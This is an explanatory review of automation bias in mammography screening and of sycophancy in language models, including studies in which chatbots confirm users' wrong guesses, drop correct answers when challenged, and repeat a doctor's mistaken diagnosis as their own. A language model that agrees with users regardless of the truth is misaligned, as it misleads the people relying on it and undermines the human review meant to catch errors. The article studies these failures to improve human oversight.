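# Mutual deference between human reviewers and AI models: evidence from mammography and language models

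## What it means for a reviewer and a model to defer to each other

Mutual deference occurs when a person reviewing an AI model's output leans towards the model's answer while the model leans towards the person's. Engineers and psychologists have studied people's over-reliance on machines since the 1980s. Research on models deferring to people is much newer and concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which often give way to their users. Mutual deference matters because much AI regulation relies on human review, and a reviewer and a model that defer to each other can settle on an answer that neither has checked. According to *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, both treat human oversight as a primary safeguard.

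For example, Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with a chatbot's help. Everyone started from 2-4-6. Suppose a participant guesses that the numbers go up by two, when the rule is only that all three must be even. The chatbot, which has been given the guess, offers 8-10-12 as the next example. That sequence fits both the rule and the guess, so the participant becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A sequence such as 2-8-14 would have fitted the rule and disproved the guess.

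The experiment had 557 participants and three rounds. In the group whose chatbot was instructed to confirm each guess, confidence rose by 9.5 points on a 100-point scale, and 8.4% of people found the rule. Results were similar in a second group, which used GPT-5.1 with no instructions about which sequences to offer. Confidence there rose by 5.4 points, and 5.9% found the rule. In a third group, the chatbot ignored the guess and gave random even numbers. Confidence fell by 56.8 points, and 29.5% found the rule, five times the rate in the second group. More people in the third group left before giving a final rating, so the exact size of the fall in confidence is uncertain. The task was also a puzzle with nothing at stake, which is very different from hospital work.

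The participant need not be reasoning badly. Batista and Griffiths work through the case of someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Write d₀ for the evidence the person starts with, h for any hypothesis about the rule, and h\* for the hypothesis the person states. An unbiased helper draws the next example, d₁, from the true process, and over many examples the person's beliefs close in on the truth. A sycophantic helper draws it from p(d | h\*), the examples one would expect if the stated guess were right. The person takes d₁ for fresh evidence. Averaged over the guesses people might state and the examples that might come back, belief after the exchange equals belief before it:

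E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

A crowd of such people learns nothing. Each of them, meanwhile, keeps receiving examples built on one guess and grows more certain of it.

### The human tendency and the model's

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. A writer shows this bias by running a spelling checker over a letter and posting it without rereading. If the letter has "form" where the writer meant "from", the checker underlines nothing and the mistake goes out. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error means acting on a machine's wrong advice, as when the checker underlines a client's unusual surname and the writer accepts the suggested "correction".

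Mosier and colleagues introduced both terms in 1998 after watching pilots in a simulated flight, according to *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on software for reading mammograms. In later laboratory studies, students did similar monitoring tasks with an automated aid. The experimenters told them that the aid sometimes failed and that the other instruments never did. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it. Alberdi and colleagues use "automation bias" more narrowly, for cases where people make more errors with the machine than without it. Someone who follows a good machine uncritically may do better on average than alone, and would then show automation bias only in the broader sense.

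The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the standard survey of the current evidence, was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries. It concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how far people have to answer for their decisions. In one experiment it cites, 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

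Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and found that people tend to place more undue trust in a system when it is harder to verify that it is working correctly. They also link this trust to confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits one's existing beliefs. People who are sure of their own judgement and know little about how AI works may rely too heavily on models that reinforce their views, as a model inclined to agree with them would.

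That inclination is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the person it is talking to, whether or not the person is right. Batista and Griffiths observe that a chatbot will probably agree with a user who asks whether films are getting longer, and also with one who asks whether they are getting shorter. Researchers test for sycophancy with questions that have known answers. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) starts from a multiple-choice question that the model answers correctly and adds one sentence endorsing a wrong option. A second version of the test lets the model answer, then asks "Are you sure?" and presents the wrong option as the user's belief.

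How often a model defers to a user depends heavily on its instructions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) repeatedly challenged GPT-5.4-mini on factual questions. With no special instructions, its accuracy under pressure was 59.6%. Instructions to put accuracy ahead of agreement raised that to 81.9%, and instructions to agree and validate cut it to 8.7%. On a set of opinion questions, the model sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% when told to judge claims on their merits. The factual test is more informative because siding with an opinion is not in itself an error.

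Agreement can also be the correct response. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. In one conversation, the model wrote that the patient had a fever, and the doctor objected that the case description mentioned none. The model was right to agree at once, because the recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual fever threshold of 100.4 °F. A reader would have to know who was right to distinguish this reply from sycophancy.

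Finally, anchoring means being pulled towards an answer seen before forming one's own. A buyer who has read a house's asking price tends to value the house closer to that price than a buyer who has not. The term also applies to models, because what a user types becomes part of the input from which the model produces its answer. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, describe a version that is hard to spot, in which a doctor's own diagnoses and proposed tests appear in the model's output as though the model had reached them independently. They call this "content steering" and distinguish it from sycophancy in the usual sense, because the model need not express agreement with anyone.

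### Who answers first

Nobody can anchor on an answer they have not seen, so the order of work decides who can defer to whom.

If the model answers first and the person reads its answer before judging the case, the person can anchor on the model, but the model cannot anchor on the person because it has not seen their view. The risk is reversed if the person answers first and the model receives that answer along with the case. Everett and colleagues tried both arrangements with doctors and named both risks.

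*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes "AI-first" from "human-first" work, and defines human-first work as requiring a provisional decision from the person before any AI recommendation appears. The definition doesn't specify whether the model sees that decision. This matters for chatbots, because people naturally type in what they think, but not for software that takes in only an image. Commit-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgment before seeing the machine's, therefore keeps the person's first judgment independent of the model's, but the model's judgment is independent only if the record stays out of its input. Committing first also doesn't make the reviewer a better judge of advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and Chappidi, 2022) found that people who committed first agreed less with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

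In the remaining arrangement, the person and the model each work from the case alone, without seeing the other's answer. Neither can anchor on the other, so if they agree, their agreement carries the weight of two opinions. Withholding the person's answer from the model is a stronger safeguard than telling the model to ignore it. In the second-opinion arm of the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors pasted their answers into the system together with the case, and those answers sometimes influenced the model's own analysis despite explicit instructions to disregard them.

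Having the reviewer and the model answer separately protects only their first answers from deference. When those answers differ, someone has to decide between them, and a reviewer who does so by arguing with the model brings back the risk of sycophancy. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior* describes the case of an operator who wrongly challenges an AI system's correct decision. If the model has learned in training that human challenges usually follow wrong answers, it may abandon the correct one, and a review meant to catch the model's errors would then introduce the reviewer's.

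### How a mammogram is screened

Breast screening has the longest record of measurements of people deferring to a machine. A mammogram is a set of X-ray images of the breasts. In England the health service invites women aged 50 up to 71 every three years, and staff usually take two images of each breast, one from above and one from the side, according to *Your guide to NHS breast screening* (2025). A reader, usually a radiologist, examines the images and decides whether to recall the woman for further tests or return her to routine screening.

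Very few of the women screened have cancer. Screening in England found 19,291 cancers in 2024/25, or 9.0 for every 1,000 women screened, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10-year high* (2026). The true number is somewhat higher because mammograms miss some cancers. When the reader examines a mammogram, nobody knows whether the woman has cancer. If the reader recalls her, a biopsy (the laboratory examination of a tissue sample) can settle the question. Otherwise, the answer comes only with follow-up, as a cancer either appears in the next few years or doesn't.

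Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a reader does. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader recalls, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader does not recall. Take 1,000 women, ten of whom have cancer. A reader who recalls eight of the ten has a sensitivity of 80%. If the same reader also recalls 40 of the 990 healthy women, specificity is 96%, and five in every six recalled women are healthy. A reader who recalled nobody would be right about 99% of the women but miss all ten cancers, so a single accuracy figure means little in screening.

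Many programmes use double reading, in which two people read the same mammogram. In blinded double reading, the second reader does not see the first's decision, so the two are in the same position as a person and a model that answer separately. When the readers disagree about recall, arbitration settles it, through either a third reader or discussion. The European Commission's initiative on breast cancer (ECIBC) uses "arbitration" only for the third reader and calls the discussion "consensus".

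Computer-aided detection (CAD) software places marks, called CAD prompts, on suspicious areas of a medical image for a human reader to examine. It became available for mammograms in 1998. In the typical procedure that Alberdi and colleagues describe, the reader interprets the mammogram as usual, then switches on the prompts, looks for anything overlooked and revises the first assessment if necessary. The designers meant the prompts to direct the reader's attention, and left the reader to judge whether cancer was present.

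A reader makes a commission error by recalling a healthy woman because of a false prompt, and an omission error by failing to recall a woman with cancer because the software did not mark the cancer. The software can miss a cancer by marking only the wrong areas or by marking nothing on the mammogram. A cancer counts as unmarked only if the mammogram has no marks at all.

Nearly all the prompts a reader sees are false alarms. One leading product of the early 2000s had a reported sensitivity of up to 90%, but in one study it placed an average of about two prompts on each case. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would produce about 2,000 prompts, though only about nine of the women would have a cancer that screening will find.

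This procedure has the person judge each case before seeing the machine's prompts, but Alberdi and colleagues suggest that the machine may still affect that first judgment. A reader who knows that prompts are coming may be more willing to pass a doubtful case at first look.

### Why the mammography evidence covers only one side

Mammography is well suited to studying automation bias because the decision is yes or no, biopsy and follow-up eventually show whether the patient had cancer, and researchers can show readers the same images with and without the software's prompts. Researchers have also selected cancers that the software missed to test whether readers would miss them too. Few other uses of AI have allowed such direct measurement for so long.

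The comparison doesn't extend to the software, because CAD's only input is the X-ray. The reader sees CAD's marks, but CAD gets no information about the reader's judgment, so it places the same marks whether the reader is alarmed by a shadow or has already dismissed it. Reader and software can still miss the same cancer, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. Alberdi and colleagues found that CAD tended to fail on most of the cancers that readers would miss unaided.

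With a language model, the reviewer and the model can also share an error because the reviewer's opinion caused the model's mistake. A CAD prompt may still mark a shadow that a radiologist has wrongly dismissed, whereas a chatbot may repeat a wrong diagnosis that a doctor types in and give reasons for it. The experiments with CAD cannot measure how much harm this adds.

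## Three experiments that gave mammogram readers wrong prompts

Studying how readers respond to a machine's mistakes requires many mistakes, and an ordinary trial of mammography software contains few. Groups in London, Cologne and Nottingham therefore assembled sets of mammograms on which the machine was wrong far more often than it would be in a clinic. The London group used CAD in the early 2000s. The Cologne group made up its own advice and told radiologists it came from an AI system. The Nottingham group used a commercial AI product and tracked the readers' eye movements.

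### A trial in which CAD seemed to do nothing

The London experiment grew out of a large UK trial. In *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, Taylor, Champness and colleagues (2005) had 50 readers examine 180 mammograms, 60 of them from women with cancer. Screening had detected 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, and a panel of radiologists had concluded that the original readers should have caught them. Each reader read every case twice, once without CAD and once with CAD prompts on a paper copy of the images. The order of the two sessions varied at random.

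On average, the prompts barely changed readers' error rates. Readers missed 24.7% of the cancers without CAD and 24.2% with it, and they wrongly recalled about 18% of the healthy women either way. Taylor and colleagues also tested 120 mammograms that they had chosen to favour CAD. Sensitivity was 81% with the prompts and 78% without, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation is that readers had seen so many false prompts that they ignored CAD altogether.

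Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, reanalysed the trial and disagreed. They examined the decisions that a reader got right in one session and wrong in the other. When CAD had marked the cancer correctly, readers did better with CAD 147 times and worse 113 times. When CAD had missed the cancer, they did better 73 times and worse 89 times. These opposite effects roughly cancelled out. If readers had acted on every correct prompt and still recalled every cancer they found without CAD, sensitivity would have risen by about ten percentage points.

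CAD's misses did little harm in this trial. Of the cancers that CAD missed, readers failed to recall 57.1% when working alone and 59.4% with CAD, a difference that could be due to chance. The clearest change was among healthy women whose mammograms had no prompts. Readers wrongly recalled 15.5% of them when working alone and 9.7% with CAD. The absence of prompts seemed to reassure readers.

### Sixty cases on which CAD did badly

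The trial included only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, too few to study closely. For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore built a new set of 60 cases. Thirty were cancers, and CAD had missed 20 of them. It had marked only the wrong areas on 11 of those mammograms and had marked nothing on the other nine.

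In Study 1, 20 readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set with CAD. The researchers did not tell them that CAD would do worse than before. They kept the set the same size as those in the trial, with about as many correctly marked cancers, so that the readers would not notice the change.

Sensitivity averaged 52%, compared with 76% for readers with CAD in the trial. Either CAD's mistakes had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see. To find out, the researchers ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers saw the same cases without CAD and recalled 68% of the cancers. The cases were harder than those in the trial, but readers with CAD also did worse on them than readers without it. The gap was widest for the unmarked cancers.

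| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD (Study 1) | Correct decisions without CAD (Study 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer marked in the right place (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer with marks only elsewhere (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Unmarked cancer (9) | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with false marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, with no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

All 20 readers in Study 1 failed to recall two of the unmarked cancers. In Study 2, six of the 19 readers recalled one of them and four recalled the other.

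Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the mammograms. Six senior readers from Study 2 re-examined the 30 cancers, this time knowing where each one was. For five cancers, at least two readers could see nothing, even with a magnifying glass. The researchers decided that six cancers were probably invisible and repeated the analysis without them. Sensitivity was then 61% with CAD and 73% without. For unmarked cancers, 33% of decisions were correct with CAD and 54% without. But four of the six excluded cancers were unmarked, so this last comparison includes only five cancers.

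A more serious weakness is that the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two conditions, because they designed Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1 and wanted readers who had no memory of the cases. The two groups had similar experience, but 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in Study 2. The readers without CAD also recalled more cases of every type, including those of healthy women. If they were simply more willing to recall, that would explain some of the difference between the groups even if CAD had no effect. It would not as easily explain why the gap was so much larger for unmarked cancers than for the other cases.

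An American study avoided the problem by having the same radiologists read with and without CAD. Stephen Taplin and colleagues gave 19 radiologists 341 mammograms in test sessions six months apart, according to Patient Care's *For Mammogram's Meaning, Radiologists Reign Over Computer*. For cancers that doctors diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, overall sensitivity was 63.2% without CAD and 62% with it. For the cancers that CAD marked, sensitivity was 82.7% without CAD and 83.1% with it. For those it did not mark, sensitivity was 37.4% without CAD and 30.1% with it.

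In the original UK trial, readers had marked each area that worried them and rated how suspicious it looked. *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) used these records to compare the same readers with and without CAD on the 45 cancers that at least one reader had missed. Using CAD made readers 3.7 percentage points less likely to rate a cancerous area as suspicious if CAD had not correctly prompted it, and 2 points more likely if it had. The direction agrees with Studies 1 and 2, but the effect is far smaller. The gap between two different groups of readers probably overstates how much CAD's misses usually affect a reader, although having no marks at all may also mislead readers more than a mark in the wrong place.

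The same records show that readers sometimes recalled a woman with cancer for the wrong reason. In about 13.5% of the decisions to recall one of these women, the reader had picked out a harmless area instead of the cancer. The proportion was the same with and without CAD. This may be how a few readers in Study 2 recalled women whose cancers their senior colleagues could not see.

Few of the readers in Study 1 seem to have realised that CAD was failing. Only ten of the 20 returned the questionnaire about it. Four of them thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, when it had missed about twice as many. Five thought the prompts were more useful than before, because fewer of them were distracting. Eight found the cases at least as easy as the earlier ones, although readers in both studies did much worse on them.

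### Two ways a missing mark can mislead

Alberdi and colleagues proposed two mechanisms. A reader who sees no marks may search the image less thoroughly and never notice the cancer. Or the reader may notice something, be unsure about it, and take the absence of a mark as a sign that it is harmless. For example, a radiologist might hesitate over a faint shadow in dense tissue, then decide against a recall because CAD hasn't marked it. She would then be using CAD to help with diagnosis as well as detection.

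Early evidence for this second mechanism came when members of the research team sat with readers who thought aloud as they worked. One reader said that without the prompt she would probably have let a case go, but that she would now recall the woman. Others gave the absence of a prompt as a reason not to recall. As of 2005, Alberdi and colleagues had found no evidence in their own studies that readers were searching less. But Trafton Drew and colleagues in Boston later found that people using CAD looked more at the areas it had marked and spent less time searching elsewhere, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation*.

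Readers can be rational to take reassurance from a missing mark. CAD placed marks on most mammograms, healthy or not, so readers could learn little from a mark but more from an image without any. Each set of 60 cases in the UK trial contained one or two unmarked cancers and between six and 11 healthy cases with no marks. A reader who assumed that every unmarked mammogram was healthy would have been right at least three times in four. In Study 1, the same assumption was right for 18 unmarked mammograms and wrong for nine.

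Alberdi and colleagues therefore doubted that readers could or should ignore missing marks. They suggested teaching readers to give a missing mark roughly the weight it deserves. They later objected to the word "complacency", which automation researchers often use for this behaviour, because a reader who sees so many false prompts may have little choice but to learn from the absence of a prompt.

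Even so, a reader who relies on the absence of CAD prompts becomes less able to catch CAD's mistakes. The habit may increase the number of correct decisions overall, because most women are healthy. But it fails when CAD has missed a cancer, which is when a screening programme most needs the reader's own judgment.

### Strong readers had more to lose

Averages over all readers can hide differences between them. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, returned to the original UK trial to ask which readers CAD had helped and on which cancers. They measured a reader's ability to tell cancers from healthy cases as

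s = sensitivity + specificity − 1

with both figures taken from the session without CAD. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0, and someone who makes no mistakes scores 1. A reader with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 96% would score 0.76. The 50 readers in the trial scored between 0.37 and 0.76. The difficulty of a cancer, d, was the proportion of readers who missed it without CAD. All 50 readers found 18 of the 60 cancers unaided, so those had a difficulty of 0.

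Povyakalo and colleagues then estimated the chance that a reader of ability s would recall a cancer of difficulty d, first with CAD and then without. The difference between the two is CAD's effect:

effect(d, s) = p_with CAD(d, s) − p_without CAD(d, s)

A positive value means that CAD helped. CAD raised the sensitivity of the 44 less discriminating readers by 1.6 percentage points on the 45 easier cancers, and lowered that of the six most discriminating readers by 14.5 points on the 15 hardest. The gain was much smaller than the loss but applied to many more decisions, so it amounts to about 32 additional correct recalls in the whole trial, against about 13 lost.

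CAD had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 hard ones. Without CAD, the strongest readers recalled 40% of the hard cancers, compared with 29% for the other readers, so they also had more correct recalls that CAD could reverse.

These figures are uncertain. The researchers chose the cutoffs between strong and weaker readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after looking at the results. The loss of 14.5 points comes from 89 decisions by six people, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 points. Some of the loss may also be regression to the mean. The six readers were classed as strong because they did well in the session without CAD, and people who do unusually well once tend to do less well the next time, with or without CAD.

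Povyakalo and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter, because a reader's ability score was not significantly related to sensitivity. But the relationship fell only just short of significance, so this is a weak defence. The 2008 analysis by Alberdi and colleagues dealt with the problem better by measuring each reader's ability over both sessions. It still suggested that CAD had worsened the performance of the best 10–20% of readers. Surprisingly, the harm appeared on cancerous areas that CAD had marked correctly. Perhaps good readers had seen so many false prompts that a prompt on a doubtful area made them less suspicious of it.

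### Radiologists given the wrong category

CAD prompts show where to look, whereas many newer systems also offer an assessment. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond when that assessment is wrong. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images on which 1 means normal and 5 means that cancer is very likely. Each mammogram came with a suggested category.

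*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, explains that the radiologists believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product. The system was actually a simulation. Its suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
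|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists, who had more than 15 years' experience on average, gave the correct category less than half the time. Dratsch said this surprised him in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. On the researchers' measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

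The fall from about 80% to 20% presumably reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so there is no unaided result against which to measure the harm alone. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate, and a radiologist could give a wrong rating without having adopted the suggested one. Some wrong ratings also don't affect the patient, since a woman whose mammogram is rated 2, for a harmless finding, can return to routine screening just like one rated 1.

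In a later experiment, Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan had six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI system and made 30% of its categories wrong by shifting them one step, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists followed the altered category in 36.1% of cases when they saw it before deciding, and changed their reading to match it in 33.9% of cases when they saw it afterwards. The least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice more often than the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

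Experience offered some protection in Cologne, yet in the UK trial CAD appeared to harm the strongest readers most. These findings are compatible because the Cologne study compared readers by years of practice and the UK trial by measured ability, and the tasks were different. An inexperienced radiologist who receives a finished answer may have few grounds for rejecting it. The UK trial tested whether readers would still find a difficult cancer, and the strongest readers were the most likely to have found it alone.

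### Eye tracking with a commercial AI system

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared unaided and AI-assisted reading by the same ten people. The readers all worked in the English breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, read them again with marks from a commercial system made by Lunit. The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers and missed 14. It had wrongly marked 14 healthy cases and correctly left the other six unmarked.

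On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. A typical reader found about ten of these cancers alone and five or six with the AI. On the 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, meaning that readers recalled fewer of these cases with the AI despite its marks. The low specificity without the AI shows that these cases looked suspicious to people as well.

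AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers had wrongly picked out an area for recall when they worked alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured the readers. Some may also have dropped a suspicion about an area because the AI had left it unmarked, as readers did in the CAD studies, though here that would have led to the correct decision.

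The eye tracker recorded fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot. On mammograms with a cancer that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. On false alarms, the average fixation shortened from 0.56 seconds without AI to 0.54 with it. Eye movements did not change when the AI was right. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that Taib and colleagues saw signs of "reduced search effort" when the AI missed a cancer, and of a more superficial look at false alarms.

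This is some of the most direct evidence that readers search less when a machine has missed a cancer. But the drop was small, about 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading, which seems too little to explain why sensitivity almost halved. The fixation rate also does not show whether readers looked at the cancer. A reader who looked straight at it and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it could have much the same rate. Both mechanisms that Alberdi and colleagues proposed may therefore have been at work.

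The experiment was a pilot, with ten readers and one AI product they had little practice using. Only 14 cancers tested how readers responded to a miss by the AI, so each one changes a reader's sensitivity by seven percentage points. Everyone also read without AI first. If the readers had become less inclined to recall anyone by the second round, sensitivity would have fallen and specificity risen even without AI. The UK trial varied the order to guard against this. But a general reluctance to recall would not readily explain why eye movements changed only on cases where the AI was wrong.

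### Why some mistakes were easier to dismiss

Missing marks misled readers in London and Nottingham, and Taplin's radiologists showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. False marks did less damage. In Study 1, readers with CAD correctly judged 92% of the healthy cases that had false marks, compared with 87% for readers without CAD. In Nottingham, false marks were associated with fewer false alarms from readers. In Cologne, by contrast, wrong categories were associated with wrong ratings, whether the categories were too high or too low.

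A likely reason is that a false mark is easy to check. The reader can look at the marked spot and decide that the shadow is only overlapping tissue. When a mark is missing, the reader has to search the whole image to discover the mistake. A wrong category is also hard to check, because it sums up the whole mammogram and the reader has to repeat the assessment.

Practice with the software probably matters too. CAD users saw false prompts on most cases and had learned to discount them. They came to believe they knew which harmless features the software would mark, and sometimes predicted a prompt before seeing it. They had far less practice with the software's misses. The radiologists in Cologne had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so they had little reason to expect a wrong one.

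But readers do not always dismiss false marks. In the 2008 analysis of the UK trial, a false prompt made readers 4.9 percentage points more likely to rate a harmless area as suspicious. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, an Italian test, 19 radiologists recalled 16.9% of women without cancer when they read without CAD and 23.9% when they used it. They also found more of the cancers with CAD, 42.1% instead of 32.2%, so it seems to have made them more willing to recall women in general.

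Inexperienced readers may find false marks harder to reject. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in an artery, on brain scans. When the AI had raised a false alarm on a scan, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" 63.3% of the time without AI and 23.3% with it. The very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time with or without AI.

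None of these experiments can show how often deference causes a missed cancer in practice, because the researchers included so many errors in the test sets. CAD missed two-thirds of the cancers in Study 1, and the AI in Nottingham missed 14 of 40. When errors are less concentrated, AI can improve the overall result. Jessie Gommers and colleagues in the Netherlands had 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and found that the radiologists were more accurate with AI than without it, according to RSNA.

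Frequent errors in an experiment could also make readers more careful than they would be at work. A CAD product that marks 90% of cancers would miss about one for every 1,000 women screened, so a reader could rarely learn from its misses. In an editorial on the Nottingham study, quoted by Hall, Paola Clauser of the Medical University of Vienna writes that radiologists who are used to an AI system performing well might not notice if its performance changes after a software update.

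## Calculating the error rate of a reviewer and a machine together

Engineers often predict a system's performance from separate measurements of its parts. This method can help apply results from test sets full of machine errors to ordinary screening. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) used it to study CAD in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, treating the reader and the software as two components of one system. The system fails when the reader does not recall a woman with cancer.

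### If both have to overlook the cancer

Their first model assumes that readers use CAD as its designers intended, giving each prompted area the same attention as the areas they noticed unaided. A cancer escapes examination only if reader and CAD both overlook it. The reader may also examine a cancer and wrongly judge it harmless, so there are two ways to fail:

P(missed cancer) = P(both overlook it) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader judges it harmless)

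Suppose the reader overlooks 20% of cancers and CAD overlooks 10%. If their failures were independent, both would overlook only 2%. But some cancers are harder to see than others, so Strigini and colleagues add a correction:

P(both overlook it) = P(CAD overlooks it) × P(reader overlooks it) + covariance

The covariance is positive when cancers that are hard for the reader to detect also tend to be hard for CAD, and negative when each tends to find the cancers the other overlooks.

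For example, suppose half of all cancers are easy and half are hard, and that the reader and CAD each miss 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Both then miss 13% of all cancers, the average of 1% for easy cancers and 25% for hard ones. Multiplying their overall miss rates of 30%, as if their errors were independent, would give only 9%. If CAD instead missed 50% of the easy cancers and 10% of the hard ones, both would miss only 5%. A machine that missed 5% of the easy cancers and 45% of the hard ones would be more accurate than this CAD but less useful to the reader, because both would miss 11.5%.

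People and language models also tend to fail on the same questions. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 3,957 questions, many of which involved supervising AI, such as spotting a deceptive answer or an unsafe plan. The human answer, taken as the most common one among three raters working without help, was wrong on 37.5% of questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer was wrong on 34.7%. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions, but both were wrong on 22%. Even so, Claude's errors overlapped less with people's than with those of a second language model, Gemini 3 Flash.

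*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how weakly a person's errors and a model's errors must be correlated for the two together to beat either alone. On real-world forecasting questions, current models did not meet these conditions by default, and instructions designed to make their errors offset people's had limited success.

Strigini and colleagues doubted that their first model described real readers. Noticing an area and judging it may not be separate steps, and researchers cannot observe where one ends and the other begins. The model also assumes that a reader judges an area the same way whether or not CAD has marked it, which is false for readers who are reassured by a missing mark.

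### If the reader responds to the machine

The second model makes no assumption about how CAD affects the reader. Write Hf for "human fails", meaning that the reader does not recall a woman with cancer. Mf means that the machine fails to mark the cancer, and Ms that it succeeds. Then:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) × P(Ms) + P(Hf|Mf) × P(Mf)

P(Hf|Ms) is the reader's chance of missing a cancer that CAD has marked, and P(Hf|Mf) is the chance of missing one that it hasn't. The difference between them is the coherence index, t:

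t = P(Hf|Mf) − P(Hf|Ms)

If t is 1, the reader is right whenever CAD is right and wrong whenever it is wrong. If t is 0, the reader does equally well in both cases. That need not mean CAD has no effect, since a distracting machine could make a reader worse on every case. Substituting t into the equation gives a simpler form:

P(Hf) = P(Hf|Ms) + P(Mf) × t

Strigini and colleagues illustrate this with two classes of cancer. The figures are invented, but they consider the sizes realistic.

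| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in a trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| CAD fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses a cancer that CAD marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses a cancer that CAD did not mark | 18% | 90% |
| Coherence index t | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Reader misses the cancer, overall | 14.3% | 60.5% |

Readers miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial but 18.9% in practice, only because difficult cancers are rarer in practice. Suppose CAD's designers could cut its failures by 90% on either easy or difficult cancers. Improving it on easy cancers, which are nine times as common as difficult ones in practice, would lower the readers' error rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. Improving it on difficult cancers would lower the rate to 17.1%, because a CAD mark makes a large difference to the reader on those cancers.

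If a CAD product marked every cancer, the readers would still miss 16.6% of them. They would fail to recall 14% of the easy cancers and 40% of the difficult ones after seeing the correct mark. Improving the machine therefore cannot bring the error rate below P(Hf|Ms). Lowering that limit requires a change in how readers judge what CAD shows them.

This reasoning holds only while readers respond to CAD in the same way. A better machine might make them less careful, which would raise both of their error rates. Strigini and colleagues expected little such change in practice, because readers see so few of CAD's misses.

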